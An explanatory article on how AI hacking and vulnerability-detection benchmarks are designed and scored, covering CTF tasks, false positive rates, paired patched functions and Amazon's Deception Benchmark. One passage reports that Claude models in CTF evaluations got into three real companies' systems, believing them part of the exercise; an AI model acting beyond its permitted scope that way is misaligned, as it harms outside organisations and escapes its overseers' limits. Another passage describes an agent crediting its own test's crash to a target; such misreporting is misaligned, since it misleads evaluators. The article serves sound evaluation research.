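# Cyber evaluations that do not promise a vulnerability exists

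## What a solver learns from the promise of a vulnerability

AI developers, government institutes and outside testing companies test how well language models can hack, to learn how much a model would help attackers and how much it would help defenders find the same weaknesses first. In a typical test, the model works inside an isolated set of machines, with a command line and common security tools, and tries to break into target software. The target contains a vulnerability, which is a mistake in code or configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other customers' records. The score is the share of targets the model breaks into.

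In most of these tests, the solver (a model, or a person taking the same test) knows that a vulnerability exists. Sometimes the instructions state this, but more often the solver can infer it, because nobody would set the task otherwise. A promise of a vulnerability is anything in a task's wording or format that lets the solver know one exists. Someone who audits real code gets no such promise. The code may contain many vulnerabilities or none, so the auditor has to decide whether there are any and when to stop looking.

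A smaller family of evaluations withholds the promise. Their designs are easiest to understand as departures from one older format, the capture-the-flag challenge.

### The capture-the-flag challenge

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), an organiser builds a program or small system with a weakness and puts a secret string, the flag, where only a successful solver can reach it. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) includes a "deliberately-introduced vulnerability" in its definition of a CTF. The solver submits the flag, and a program compares it with the stored answer. The flag is therefore an oracle, a check that determines without human judgment whether an attempt succeeded.

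*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents, language models that issue commands and read the results in a loop, on 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each task has a short description (often little more than an instruction to capture the flag on a named server), some starter files and an evaluator that checks for the flag. In the competitions, the fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. In the original tests without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

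Those scores are long out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 100% on Cybench, and Anthropic, which makes both, considers the benchmark saturated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on CTF challenges from the authors' own institute, RAND. In an earlier study, people with AI assistance had almost never solved the harder challenges; Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, then solved every one in under an hour. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a general move away from static tests for this reason. But even a perfect score on a harder CTF would not show whether a model can recognise a program with nothing wrong in it, because no CTF tests for that.

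Every Cybench task has a known path from the supplied files to the flag, which matters more here than the benchmark's difficulty. Many published challenges do not build or are unsolvable as distributed, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task. An automated process runs the scripts to confirm that each flag is obtainable, and a separate probe checks whether each server is up. These checks are good practice, since without them a solver might fail because a task is broken, and they also make the promise of a vulnerability true.

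### What the format gives away

Zhang and colleagues' instructions to their agent include the sentence "You do not know anything about this problem so far," but strictly speaking, the agent already has a fair amount of information about it.

A solver that has been promised a vulnerability knows there is a flaw to find, so it reads odd-looking code as a lead and treats a failed attempt as a reason to try elsewhere rather than as evidence that the program is sound. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) measured something close to this in people. The researchers asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change, without mentioning security. Each change contained one of two vulnerabilities. One was SQL injection, in which text typed by a user can become part of a command to a database. The other let a user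 enter a negative quantity and profit from it. Eighty participants missed the vulnerability. The researchers then told them that the change contained one, without naming the type, and invited them to look again. Twenty of the 80 found it: 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative quantity.

Knowing that a vulnerability existed therefore helped reviewers find it, and helped much more with a textbook flaw than with an obscure one. How much it helped is hard to say, because no group looked again without the warning and everyone had answered questions about security between the two reviews. The warning itself probably accounts for fewer than 20 finds. It also had a drawback, since reviewers who know there is something to find have little reason to doubt a bug once they have found one. Eight of the explanations from people who never found the negative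 quantity were that they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues had put that bug in the code to check whether participants were paying attention.

The solver also knows roughly how many flaws to expect. A CTF task usually has one intended route, sometimes with two or three steps. Cybench's task MOTP, a login page with one-time passwords, has two weaknesses. The supplied files expose a username and password, and a faulty check lets a user bypass the one-time passwords. A solver who finds the credentials but not the flag knows that another step remains. Once the solver has the flag, the task is finished, and there is no need to look for other flaws. An auditor has no flag to show whether the work is finished and must decide when to stop.

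The promise also implies that the flaw can be exploited with the tools and files supplied, which rules out any theory that needs special hardware or a missing password. It also makes every supplied file a hint. MOTP, for example, comes with eight files, two of them style sheets. Treating everything within reach as part of the puzzle can go badly wrong when the test environment is not fully isolated. In three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 evaluation runs, models working on a CTF got into the systems of real organisations. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude believed those systems were part of the exercise.

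When a task promises a vulnerability, a solver never gains by giving up. Stopping early scores zero, the same as submitting a wrong flag, so any chance of success justifies another attempt until the budget runs out. In the original Cybench tests, that budget was 15 steps for a run without hints. The solver never has to decide when to end the search, because the benchmark's designers have already set the limit. In an audit, "nothing found" can be the correct report, and someone has to decide when the evidence supports it.

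The solver can also tell when it has succeeded. Cybench gives the agent a template of the flag, with asterisks for the unknown characters, so it can recognise the flag when it finds it. In the default settings that Honarvar and colleagues used, the agent may submit up to three flags in a run. It doesn't have to submit one, because Cybench's evaluator also gives credit if the flag appears in the output of a command. Any wrong theories the agent tries along the way don't affect its score, and it never has to commit to a claim that a particular vulnerability exists.

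The confirmation is only as reliable as the oracle. It is easier to crash a program by accident than to obtain a random string behind a barrier. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented benchmark in which an agent writes a test program that has its own bug. The test program crashes, the agent attributes the crash to the target, and the grader awards the point because it checks only for a crash. The article also hypothesizes that models that have learned how CTF challenges are built may score higher without being better at security, even if they have never seen the particular tasks. It does not test this hypothesis, but the hypothesis is plausible because a solver could learn much of the above just from reading old challenges.

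### Search, judgment and exploitation

Breaking a target takes at least three skills, and the promise does not affect them equally.

A web shop lets staff look up customers by name, and somewhere in its code a function passes the typed name to a database. Finding that function is search, which means deciding where to look, and for how long, in a target too large for anyone to read closely. The function mentions the typed name right next to a database command, which looks like SQL injection. A closer reading shows that the programmer used a parameterised query. The database receives the command and the name separately and treats the name purely as data, so nothing a user types can change the command. Seeing this and reporting nothing is judgment, which means deciding whether a suspicious piece of code is a real vulnerability. If another function in the shop did paste the name into the command,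 turning that known flaw into a working attack would be exploitation.

A solver with poor judgment would report the parameterised query. In a CTF this only wastes a few minutes, because the attack yields no flag and the solver moves on to the next function without a penalty. The format does test judgment a little, since a solver who chases every false lead may run out of steps, but trial and error can replace much of it. The solver still has to exploit the real vulnerability to get the flag.

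The single score also does not show which skill was missing. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practitioner's survey of such benchmarks, points out that a model can score zero because it never found the vulnerability or because it found the vulnerability but could not exploit it.

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports results on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, that suggest agents often fail because they don't search enough. When agents built on older models received no description of the flaw, insufficient exploration accounted for 67.5% to 80% of their failures. When they received a description, it accounted for 37.5% to 55%.

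MOTP is a small example of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues split 17 of their tasks into a series of questions, each of which contains a hint. Without the questions, no model in the original tests identified the faulty password check. With them, GPT-4o first named the wrong file, but the next question happened to mention the right one, and GPT-4o then identified the mistake and captured the flag. Both Claude models in the test also identified the weaknesses once they had the questions, but failed to exploit them. Models therefore failed this task in two different ways, by not finding the weaknesses and by not exploiting them, and the plain score would have recorded both as zero.

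Honarvar and colleagues tested search differently, by padding existing challenges with redundant code that leaves the solution unchanged. Adding useless functions had little effect (the average score was about 94%), but adding a mixture of loops, conditions, functions and comments lowered the average to 64%. These challenges test whether a solver can search through irrelevant code, but the solver still knows there is something to find.

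### Counting the errors

To measure judgment, an evaluator needs both safe and vulnerable items, and a record of every verdict. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. It catches 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly reports 10% of the safe ones.

| | 10 vulnerable functions | 990 safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a vulnerability | 9 true claims | 99 false claims |
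| Model reports nothing | 1 missed vulnerability | 891 correct silences |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities that the model finds, here 9 of 10. The false negative rate is the remainder, 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the model calls vulnerable, here 99 of 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of claims that are right: 9 of 108, or about 8%.
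- The report rate is the share of all items that the model calls vulnerable, rightly or wrongly: 108 of 1,000, or 10.8%.
- Prevalence is the share of items that are vulnerable, here 1%.

A model that is right about 90% of functions of either kind thus produces eleven false claims for every true one. The cause is prevalence. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

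If half of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the same model would make 450 true claims and 50 false ones, for a precision of 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9% to reach even 50% precision. Accuracy is also misleading at that prevalence, because the model scores 90% while a program that never reports anything scores 99%.

Every target in a CTF set is vulnerable, so the false positive rate, the share of safe targets that a solver reports as vulnerable, is undefined.

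These measures also show more directly how a hint affects a model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 benign counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. Some prompts stated that an automated analysis had marked the function VULNERABLE, and others that it had marked it SAFE. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 percentage points higher with the VULNERABLE label than with the SAFE label, and its false positive rate was 32 points higher. GPT 5.2 moved in the opposite direction, with recall 9 points lower and a false positive rate 11 points lower under the VULNERABLE label. Other cues varied the supposed author of the code and the framing of the task. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, a one-point change in recall went with a 0.994-point change in the false positive rate (correlation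 0.965), and precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, where blind guessing would give 0.50.

The hints changed how readily the models reported vulnerabilities but hardly changed how well they told the two kinds of code apart. In realistic code, where few functions are vulnerable, a hint that raises both recall and false positives can add far more false claims than true ones. If it raises recall from 70% to 90% and the false positive rate from 10% to 30%, then in the example of 1,000 functions it adds 2 true claims and 198 false ones.

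It is less clear how far this applies to the promise in a CTF. Shahriar and colleagues asked for a single verdict on an isolated function, with an explanation of at most ten words. An agent that can run the code might use a hint as a reason to look harder, as some of Braz and colleagues' participants presumably did. A label from an automated tool is also weaker than a guarantee. The evidence on surrounding text is mixed, too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on frontier models. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any gain in recall reported without a false positive rate.

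### Three ways to withhold the promise

The most direct way to avoid promising a vulnerability is to include patched or clean targets. A patched target is code in which someone has fixed one known vulnerability, though others may remain. A clean target has no known vulnerability, but it isn't proven to have none. With such targets in the set, reporting nothing can be the right answer, and the evaluator can report a false positive rate alongside recall, or give credit only when a model gets both a vulnerable function and its patched version right. A solver who knows that exactly half of the items are vulnerable still has some of the information a promise would give, and that proportion is far from the one in real code. A claim that the answer key marks as false may also turn out to be a new discovery. The SCONE-Bench study, which introduced a benchmark of smart contracts (programs that hold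 and move cryptocurrency), looked for such discoveries by having two models scan 2,849 newly deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities.

Another option is for the evaluator to keep a list of known vulnerabilities without telling the solver how many it contains. Finding one no longer ends the task, so the solver has to decide whether to keep looking. The natural scores are recall, the share of listed vulnerabilities the solver finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are correct. Scoring recall alone would reward a model for reporting everything that looks odd, so some scoring rules subtract points for false claims.

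The most open-ended evaluation is an audit in which the solver receives real software and a broad instruction to find security problems. Nobody has a complete list of the software's flaws, so recall cannot be computed. Each claim needs its own check, which may be a proof of vulnerability (an input that triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program), an automatic validator, or an expert who reads the report. Precision depends on how good that check is, and a real flaw that the check cannot confirm may count as a false claim.

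In all three designs, it matters who has access to the oracle and when. A solver that can submit any number of times and see each result can try every theory and keep the one that works, much as in a CTF. It has to judge its claims for itself if the check runs only after it has committed to them.

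## Vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions

A paired test shows a model a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after its security fix. The model scores only if it labels the first version vulnerable and the second not vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and a dataset called PrimeVul. The dataset draws on CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and keeps only those that developers fixed with one change to one function.

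The difference between the versions can be tiny. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a C function that assembles a message piece by piece and tracks its length in a variable that cannot hold numbers above about 65,000. A longer message made the count wrap around, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The fix only gives the variable a larger type. A reviewer who understands the flaw will judge the two versions differently, rather than giving both the same verdict because C code that joins strings is often dangerous.

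Nothing in the test tells the model which version it has. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, for example, told their models that the function "may or may not be vulnerable." Each pair then has one of four outcomes:

| | Model reports the patched version | Model clears the patched version |
|---|---|---|
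| **Model reports the vulnerable version** | both reported | correct |
| **Model clears the vulnerable version** | reversed | both cleared |

### What guessing earns

Suppose a model ignores the code and reports every function with the same probability p. It reports a vulnerable version with probability p and, independently, clears the patched version with probability 1 − p. The four outcomes then occur at these rates:

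- correct: p(1 − p)
- reversed: (1 − p)p
- both reported: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²

A model that guesses at random which functions are vulnerable will, on average, produce as many correct pairs as reversed pairs, however many functions it reports. Its net score, the rate of correct pairs minus the rate of reversed pairs, is therefore zero on average. The rate of correct pairs alone is less informative, because a model can raise it to 25% by reporting half of all functions at random.

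The net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, the measures used in the previous section. Recall is the share of pairs that are correct or both reported, and the false positive rate is the share that are reversed or both reported, so the both-reported pairs cancel in the subtraction. The hints that Shahriar and colleagues added to their prompts moved recall and the false positive rate in the same direction and by almost the same amount, so they would hardly have changed a net score.

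Many studies report F1 instead, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Half of the functions in a paired set are vulnerable, so a model that labels functions vulnerable at random with probability p has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of p. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + 2p), which rises from 0.50 for a coin toss to a maximum of 0.67 when the model labels every function vulnerable.

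Early results look much like guessing. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek and colleagues, 2024) tested models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo. According to Li and colleagues, all of them were right about 50% to 55% of the time when the two classes were weighted equally, a net score between 0 and 0.10. On PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4 judged both versions correctly in 12.9% of cases when instructed to reason step by step, and labeled both versions vulnerable in 54.3%.

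### Sixty-eight models under one protocol

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compares 68 newer and older models with the guesser described above. It is a preprint from a company, Striga, so its figures are provisional until other groups repeat them.

The two researchers used six sets of pairs. Four (PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul) come from real security fixes, and a small one, SecLLMHolmes, contains 33 hand-picked pairs. The researchers pooled the sixth, 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions, from several sources. Seven models accessed through an API, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, judged up to 200 pairs from each published set and 1,000 from the pooled one. Another 61 models, all open and with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, judged the same 1,000 pooled pairs. Each model judged each version three times,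 and the researchers used the majority verdict.

Sets like these are known for bad labels. A commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change unrelated code, so a dataset that marks every changed function as vulnerable will mislabel some. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an audit by Croft and colleagues (2023) that found 20% to 71% of labels inaccurate in datasets built from security fixes. PrimeVul avoids much of this problem by including only single-function fixes. Half of the 1,000 pooled pairs have stronger evidence, because someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. Even so, the seven API models averaged only 16% correct pairs on the pooled set, compared with 12% on PrimeVul. Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect reviewer could get, but they are unlikely to be the main reason these scores are so low.

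The table gives the results for four models on the 1,000 pooled pairs, with two kinds of guesser for comparison.

| | Correct | Both reported | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 0.59 |
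| Guesser that reports everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 found 93% of the vulnerable functions, which sounds impressive until one sees that it also reported 84% of the patched ones. Opus 4.8 reported 71% and 55%. By F1, GPT-5.2 is the better model, with the same score as a guesser that reports everything. By net score, Opus 4.8 is clearly ahead. (Patched functions are hard cases, since they still resemble code in which someone once found a flaw. Both models would probably report fewer ordinary safe functions.)

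The pattern held across all six sets. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint-highest F1 on five of them, but never ranked above fifth of the seven models for correct pairs. Over the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs where the model reported both versions, but only +0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46) with the share of correct pairs. Ranking these models by F1 is therefore close to ranking them by how often they report both versions.

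The share of correct pairs also has a weakness, since a coin toss would score higher than 65 of the 68 models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs correct than Opus 4.8 on four of the six sets. But it also reversed many more pairs, and it leads on only two sets by the net score, which subtracts reversed pairs from correct ones.

For 37 of the 68 models, all of them among the 61 open models, the net score on the pooled pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The seven API models scored slightly above zero, and 23 of the open models also scored above zero. Specialized security training did not help, as seven open models that had received it scored between −0.03 and +0.04.

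For 64 of the 68 models, the two versions of a function got the same verdict more often than independent guesses would produce, so a net score near zero does not mean that the verdicts were random. The models were reacting mostly to the text that both versions share. Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts in only 196 of the 1,000 pairs. In 177 of those, or about 90%, it correctly flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one. The figure for Qwen3-8B was 65%.

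Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether details of their protocol could explain the low scores. Replacing the automatic reading of verdicts with a language model that read the whole answer changed the share of correct pairs by a median of 0.1 percentage points. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens added about 2 points on a sample of 90 pairs, with an interval that included zero. But they did not vary the prompt's wording, and five of the six sets rely largely or wholly on public code that the models may have seen in training.

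### A signal that the verdicts do not use

Models could score low because the text of a function doesn't contain enough information to tell the two versions apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes the code). They used the probe to rank the two versions in each pair by how vulnerable they looked, so guessing would score 50%.

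On six small open models, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of all pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts, converted to the same scale, ranked 50% to 57% correctly. Taken at face value, these results mean the models had information they did not use in their verdicts.

Function length may explain part of the result. Most fixes add code, and the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one would do better than the probe. The researchers separately tested 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still got 78% of these right, against 64% for a baseline that only counts which words and symbols appear. But on 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code, the median fell to 55%.

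The probe had evidently learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as an extra check. That is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the check was needed or whether it works. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one, because it requires no threshold for how suspicious code must be before it is flagged. The experiment shows that the text differs in ways a simple classifier can detect, but not that the models understood the flaws and failed to report them.

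### Giving the model the surrounding code

A fairer complaint about these tests is that a function alone may not show whether it is vulnerable. GPT-4o reported a vulnerability in the patched version of the message function because a request for more memory might fail, and the next line would then use an invalid address. That would be a reasonable worry in most C programs, but this project requests memory through its own function, which shuts the program down if the request fails. That function's code is elsewhere, so a human expert who saw only the patched function might well have made the same report. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection by Risse and colleagues (2025), who found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Nobody measured how well people do on the pairs in the Striga study, so it is unclear how high a good reviewer could score.

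One approach is to let the model look up the code around a function. Yildiz and colleagues built JitVul from 879 CVEs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version of a function and its complete repository. They compared plain models, which saw only the function, with agents that could also look up the functions that call it, the functions it calls, and the code of each. GPT-4o got 1.0% of pairs correct as a plain model and 17.6% as an agent, though its F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.58. GPT-4o mini improved from 3.4% of pairs to 12.6%.

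Yildiz and colleagues attribute the agents' improvement to their access to the surrounding code. But the plain models reported nearly every function as vulnerable, and an agent that simply reports fewer will get more pairs correct by chance. A guesser with the agent's F1 of 0.58 would report about 68% of functions and get 22% of pairs correct, which is more than the agent did. Precision stayed around 50% for all the methods, and reversed pairs usually became more common as correct ones did. Both suggest that the net scores were small. GPT-4o also reached 17.6% without any tools when the prompt asked it to work step by step and included ten worked pairs as examples. Adding automatically selected related functions to the plain prompt left it at 1.0%.

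Li and colleagues make the strongest case that missing context explains the poor results. They assembled 2,000 pairs from 364 projects and supplied each function with the code it depends on, such as the functions it calls and the definitions of its data types. This supporting code averaged 13,249 tokens, about eight times the length of the functions. They then tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. With the function alone, precision was between 50% and 55% for nearly all models. With CORRECT, their full method, precision came close to 80% for the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 37% of pairs correct and an accuracy of 67%, equivalent to a net score of 0.34. In the Striga study, which showed it only the function, DeepSeek-R1 had a net score of 0.13 on the pooled pairs.

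However, CORRECT changes more than the amount of context. Its prompt describes types of weakness to look for, marks the suspect lines with the word "potential", and restricts the analysis to them. The researchers could choose those lines only because they knew where the flaw was. The marks don't reveal whether the model has the vulnerable or the patched version, but they remove most of the need to search by showing which part of the function is suspect.

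CORRECT also scores answers differently, using a second model, GPT-4o, to compare each explanation with the known flaw. If the model under test calls a patched function vulnerable because of some other supposed flaw, CORRECT doesn't count this as a false claim. In its strict mode, CORRECT tells the model to disregard that flaw and look again, for up to four rounds.

This leniency is reasonable, because a model that finds a second, real vulnerability in a patched function should not lose points for it. The same difficulty arises in CyberGym and BountyBench, where agents search whole, real programs. But CORRECT could also score a model that reports a non-existent bug in a patched function as if it had correctly reported nothing. CORRECT's precision of nearly 80% therefore covers claims about one particular flaw per function, and is a poor guide to how many false claims a developer would receive.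 One way to avoid the problem is to write safe samples on purpose, as Amazon did for its Deception Benchmark, so that the answer key doesn't depend on what a patch left behind.

Context probably helps, but it is hard to tell how much because the headline results combine it with the marked lines and more lenient scoring. A description of what the code should do may also help. In a study by Wang and Huang (2026), which Cichoń and Dmitruk cite, cooperating agents wrote such a description and then checked the code against it. The agents got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs correct, while the best result Cichoń and Dmitruk found for an untuned model on any published set was about 22%.

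Li and colleagues also read the explanations in cases where DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 disagreed about a patched function. R1 was wrong in 21 of these cases. It overlooked the fix in 2 of them, and in the other 19 it discussed the fix but wrongly concluded that it was inadequate. V3 overlooked the fix in 6 of its 16 errors. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model may give both versions the same verdict because it misjudges whether the fix works, not only because it overlooks the fix.

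### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A paired test can also overstate a model's ability. If the model flags the vulnerable version because of a harmless line and clears the patched version for no good reason, the pair still counts as correct.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured how often correct verdicts have bad explanations. They gave ten models the vulnerable and patched versions of the code, with its surrounding context, for 114 CVEs whose root causes human experts had checked. In half the trials, the prompt also named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then compared each model's explanation with the verified cause.

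Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported a function as vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and described the faulty line as good practice. A developer who relied on that report would have changed harmless code and left the vulnerability in place.

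The gap was widest for models that reported nearly everything. Llama 3.1 8B found more than 80% of the vulnerable functions with the basic prompt, mostly because it reported so many functions as vulnerable, but it identified the right cause in fewer than 10%. Stronger models did better, but even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

The 30.3% figure depends on an automatic judge, GPT-5. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts on 400 explanations and found that it was mistaken about 9% of the explanations it had called wrong and 1.5% of those it had called right. It would also mark a correct description of a different, real flaw as wrong, because the answer key contains only one cause per function. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the effect.

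Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into 12 kinds. One of the most common cites the evidence for a vulnerability and omits the evidence against it, such as a check that already prevents the attack. Reporting the parameterised query in the previous section's web shop is the same mistake. In a paired test that records only verdicts, an explanation like this earns credit whenever the function is vulnerable for some other reason.

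Requiring the model to identify the right cause therefore makes the test a better measure of judgment, but it means relying on another language model as a grader. It also makes the model's report more useful, since a developer has to know what to repair.

### Showing both versions at once

All of these tests put the two versions in separate prompts, whereas *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) puts them in the same one. The benchmark starts from 377 files of the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small synthetic C programs, each with a safe and an unsafe function. The researchers removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then asked the model to label each function as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unknown.

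When the functions appeared separately, several models tended to report every function as vulnerable. Both sizes of CodeLlama correctly labeled all the unsafe functions but none of the safe ones. Llama 3.1 8B distinguished them better, correctly labeling 55.2% of the unsafe functions and 66.3% of the safe ones, and the researchers chose it for the experiment with joint prompts. Its score rose from 60.7% with separate prompts to 86.2% when each prompt contained both versions of a function.

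The prompt, as the paper describes it, does not state that one of the two functions is vulnerable, but the layout may reveal it. A solver that has to label two nearly identical functions shown side by side can reasonably guess that one is a patched copy of the other. It then only has to decide which looks safer, and an extra check in one of them is a strong clue. This is the same easier task that the linear probe performed. It partly restores the promise of a vulnerability, because the solver no longer has to consider that both functions might be safe.

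*SV-TrustEval-C* suggests instead that the model may have recognised an arrangement it had seen in training, because Juliet is public and often places safe and unsafe code next to each other. As evidence, it cites a harder set of questions about altered versions of the programs, which the model cannot have seen. On these questions, the score fell from 36.9% to 12.3% when related questions shared a prompt.

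The two scores in each comparison seem to measure different things, though. The paper defines a pair as correct only if every answer in it is correct. Llama 3.1 8B got 55.2% of the unsafe functions right when shown them individually, so it cannot have got 60.7% of pairs right. The 60.7% is the average of its accuracy on unsafe and safe functions. If the 86.2% does count whole pairs, the joint prompt helped more than the paper reports. The decline on the altered programs may not be real, because a model that gets 36.9% of single questions right would get two independent answers right about 13.6% of the time, close to the 12.3% in the joint prompts.

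The large gain on the original programs is thus probably real, but it comes from one small model, and either memory or the layout could have produced it. An evaluator could distinguish these two causes by including some prompts with two safe functions and some with two vulnerable ones. A model that had only inferred that one function in each pair must be vulnerable would wrongly report a vulnerability in every safe pair.

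## Amazon's Deception Benchmark of safe code that looks vulnerable

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark, which has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, along with results for 12 models from five companies. The samples cover more than 70 categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security flaw types. A model has to label each sample vulnerable or safe, without hints. AWS deliberately wrote safe code instead of relying on patched functions, which may contain other flaws.

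AWS's announcement, *The state of AI for security*, overstates the benchmark's novelty by presenting it as the first to measure whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms. PrimeVul's pairs did so two years earlier. The new part is the safe code, which AWS designed to look dangerous. In some samples, the protection isn't in the code at all.

### Protection inside and outside the code

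AWS scores 9,695 of the samples, of which 6,988 are code-level challenges. These come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small fix. In one example from AWS, a Python web application passes a user's input to a database. The code looks vulnerable to SQL injection but is safe because it uses a parameterised query, like the web shop described earlier.

The other 2,707 are environment-gated challenges, in which the code stays the same and only the deployment changes. One of AWS's examples involves server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider makes a server send a request to an address the outsider chooses. If a service fetches any web address a user types, an attacker could enter the address of an internal database that only the company's own machines can reach. The attack fails if the service runs under a Kubernetes Network Policy, a configuration file that restricts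 its connections, that blocks internal addresses. To label the sample correctly, a model has to read the policy and work out whether it stops the attack.

This design removes a shortcut found in the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, where length alone often revealed the patched version. If two samples contain identical code, nothing in the code can reveal which is safe, though the configuration could still provide a shortcut if a restrictive policy nearly always means "safe". AWS reports that models did worse on the environment-gated samples because they flagged the code as vulnerable and ignored the policy next to it, but the announcement gives no separate error rates for these samples.

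It is debatable whether these samples should be labeled "safe". A good reviewer might report the service that fetches any address, because its only protection is a rule that someone could relax next month or forget when moving the service to another cluster. The benchmark would count that report as a false claim. The label is correct if the question is whether an attacker could exploit the system today, but a developer may also want to know about weak code that is protected only by something outside it. A richer answer format would let a reviewer report both whether the system is exploitable and whether the code is weak. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component is exploitable, experts label each case with both a status and a justification.

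### Hard samples and private labels

AWS generated each sample, tested it on leading models, then repeatedly made it harder and retested it. It discarded samples that models easily got right. The process used tens of billions of tokens.

Code that fools strong models may also fool whoever labels it, so AWS audited the labels. Several reviewers examined each sample without seeing one another's verdicts or the reasoning behind the original label. If they disagreed, an adjudicator weighed the original reasoning, and unresolved cases went to human adjudicators. AWS repeated the audit until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples, with a target of under 1% still in dispute after human adjudication. It moved samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool rather than correcting the labels, so a mistaken reviewer could remove a sample from scoring but could not introduce a wrong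 label.

People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors. The true error rate could still be up to about 3%, but that is far too low to explain false positive rates of 40% or more. However, the audit also removes cases on which competent reviewers disagree, which a real auditor would have to decide.

The public release contains the samples but not the labels. Developers submit their predictions to AWS, which scores them. AWS also mixes in 5,127 unscored samples without revealing which they are, which makes it harder to tune a system to the benchmark. *VEX-Bench* withholds its labels too, because an agent with web access could otherwise look up the answers. *OpenAnt* (2026) points out that two older public sets of test programs, Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, are probably in the training data of current models, and that they contain clues that let a model infer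 the type of flaw without analysing the code.

Private labels also make the AWS benchmark hard to check. Outsiders cannot look for labelling mistakes or test directly whether a trivial feature, such as length, predicts the answer. They could test length indirectly by submitting predictions that call the longer version of each code-level pair safe, because the release includes both versions and anyone can match them. A system with access to the whole dataset could also infer that one version in each pair is vulnerable, which a model shown one sample at a time cannot do.

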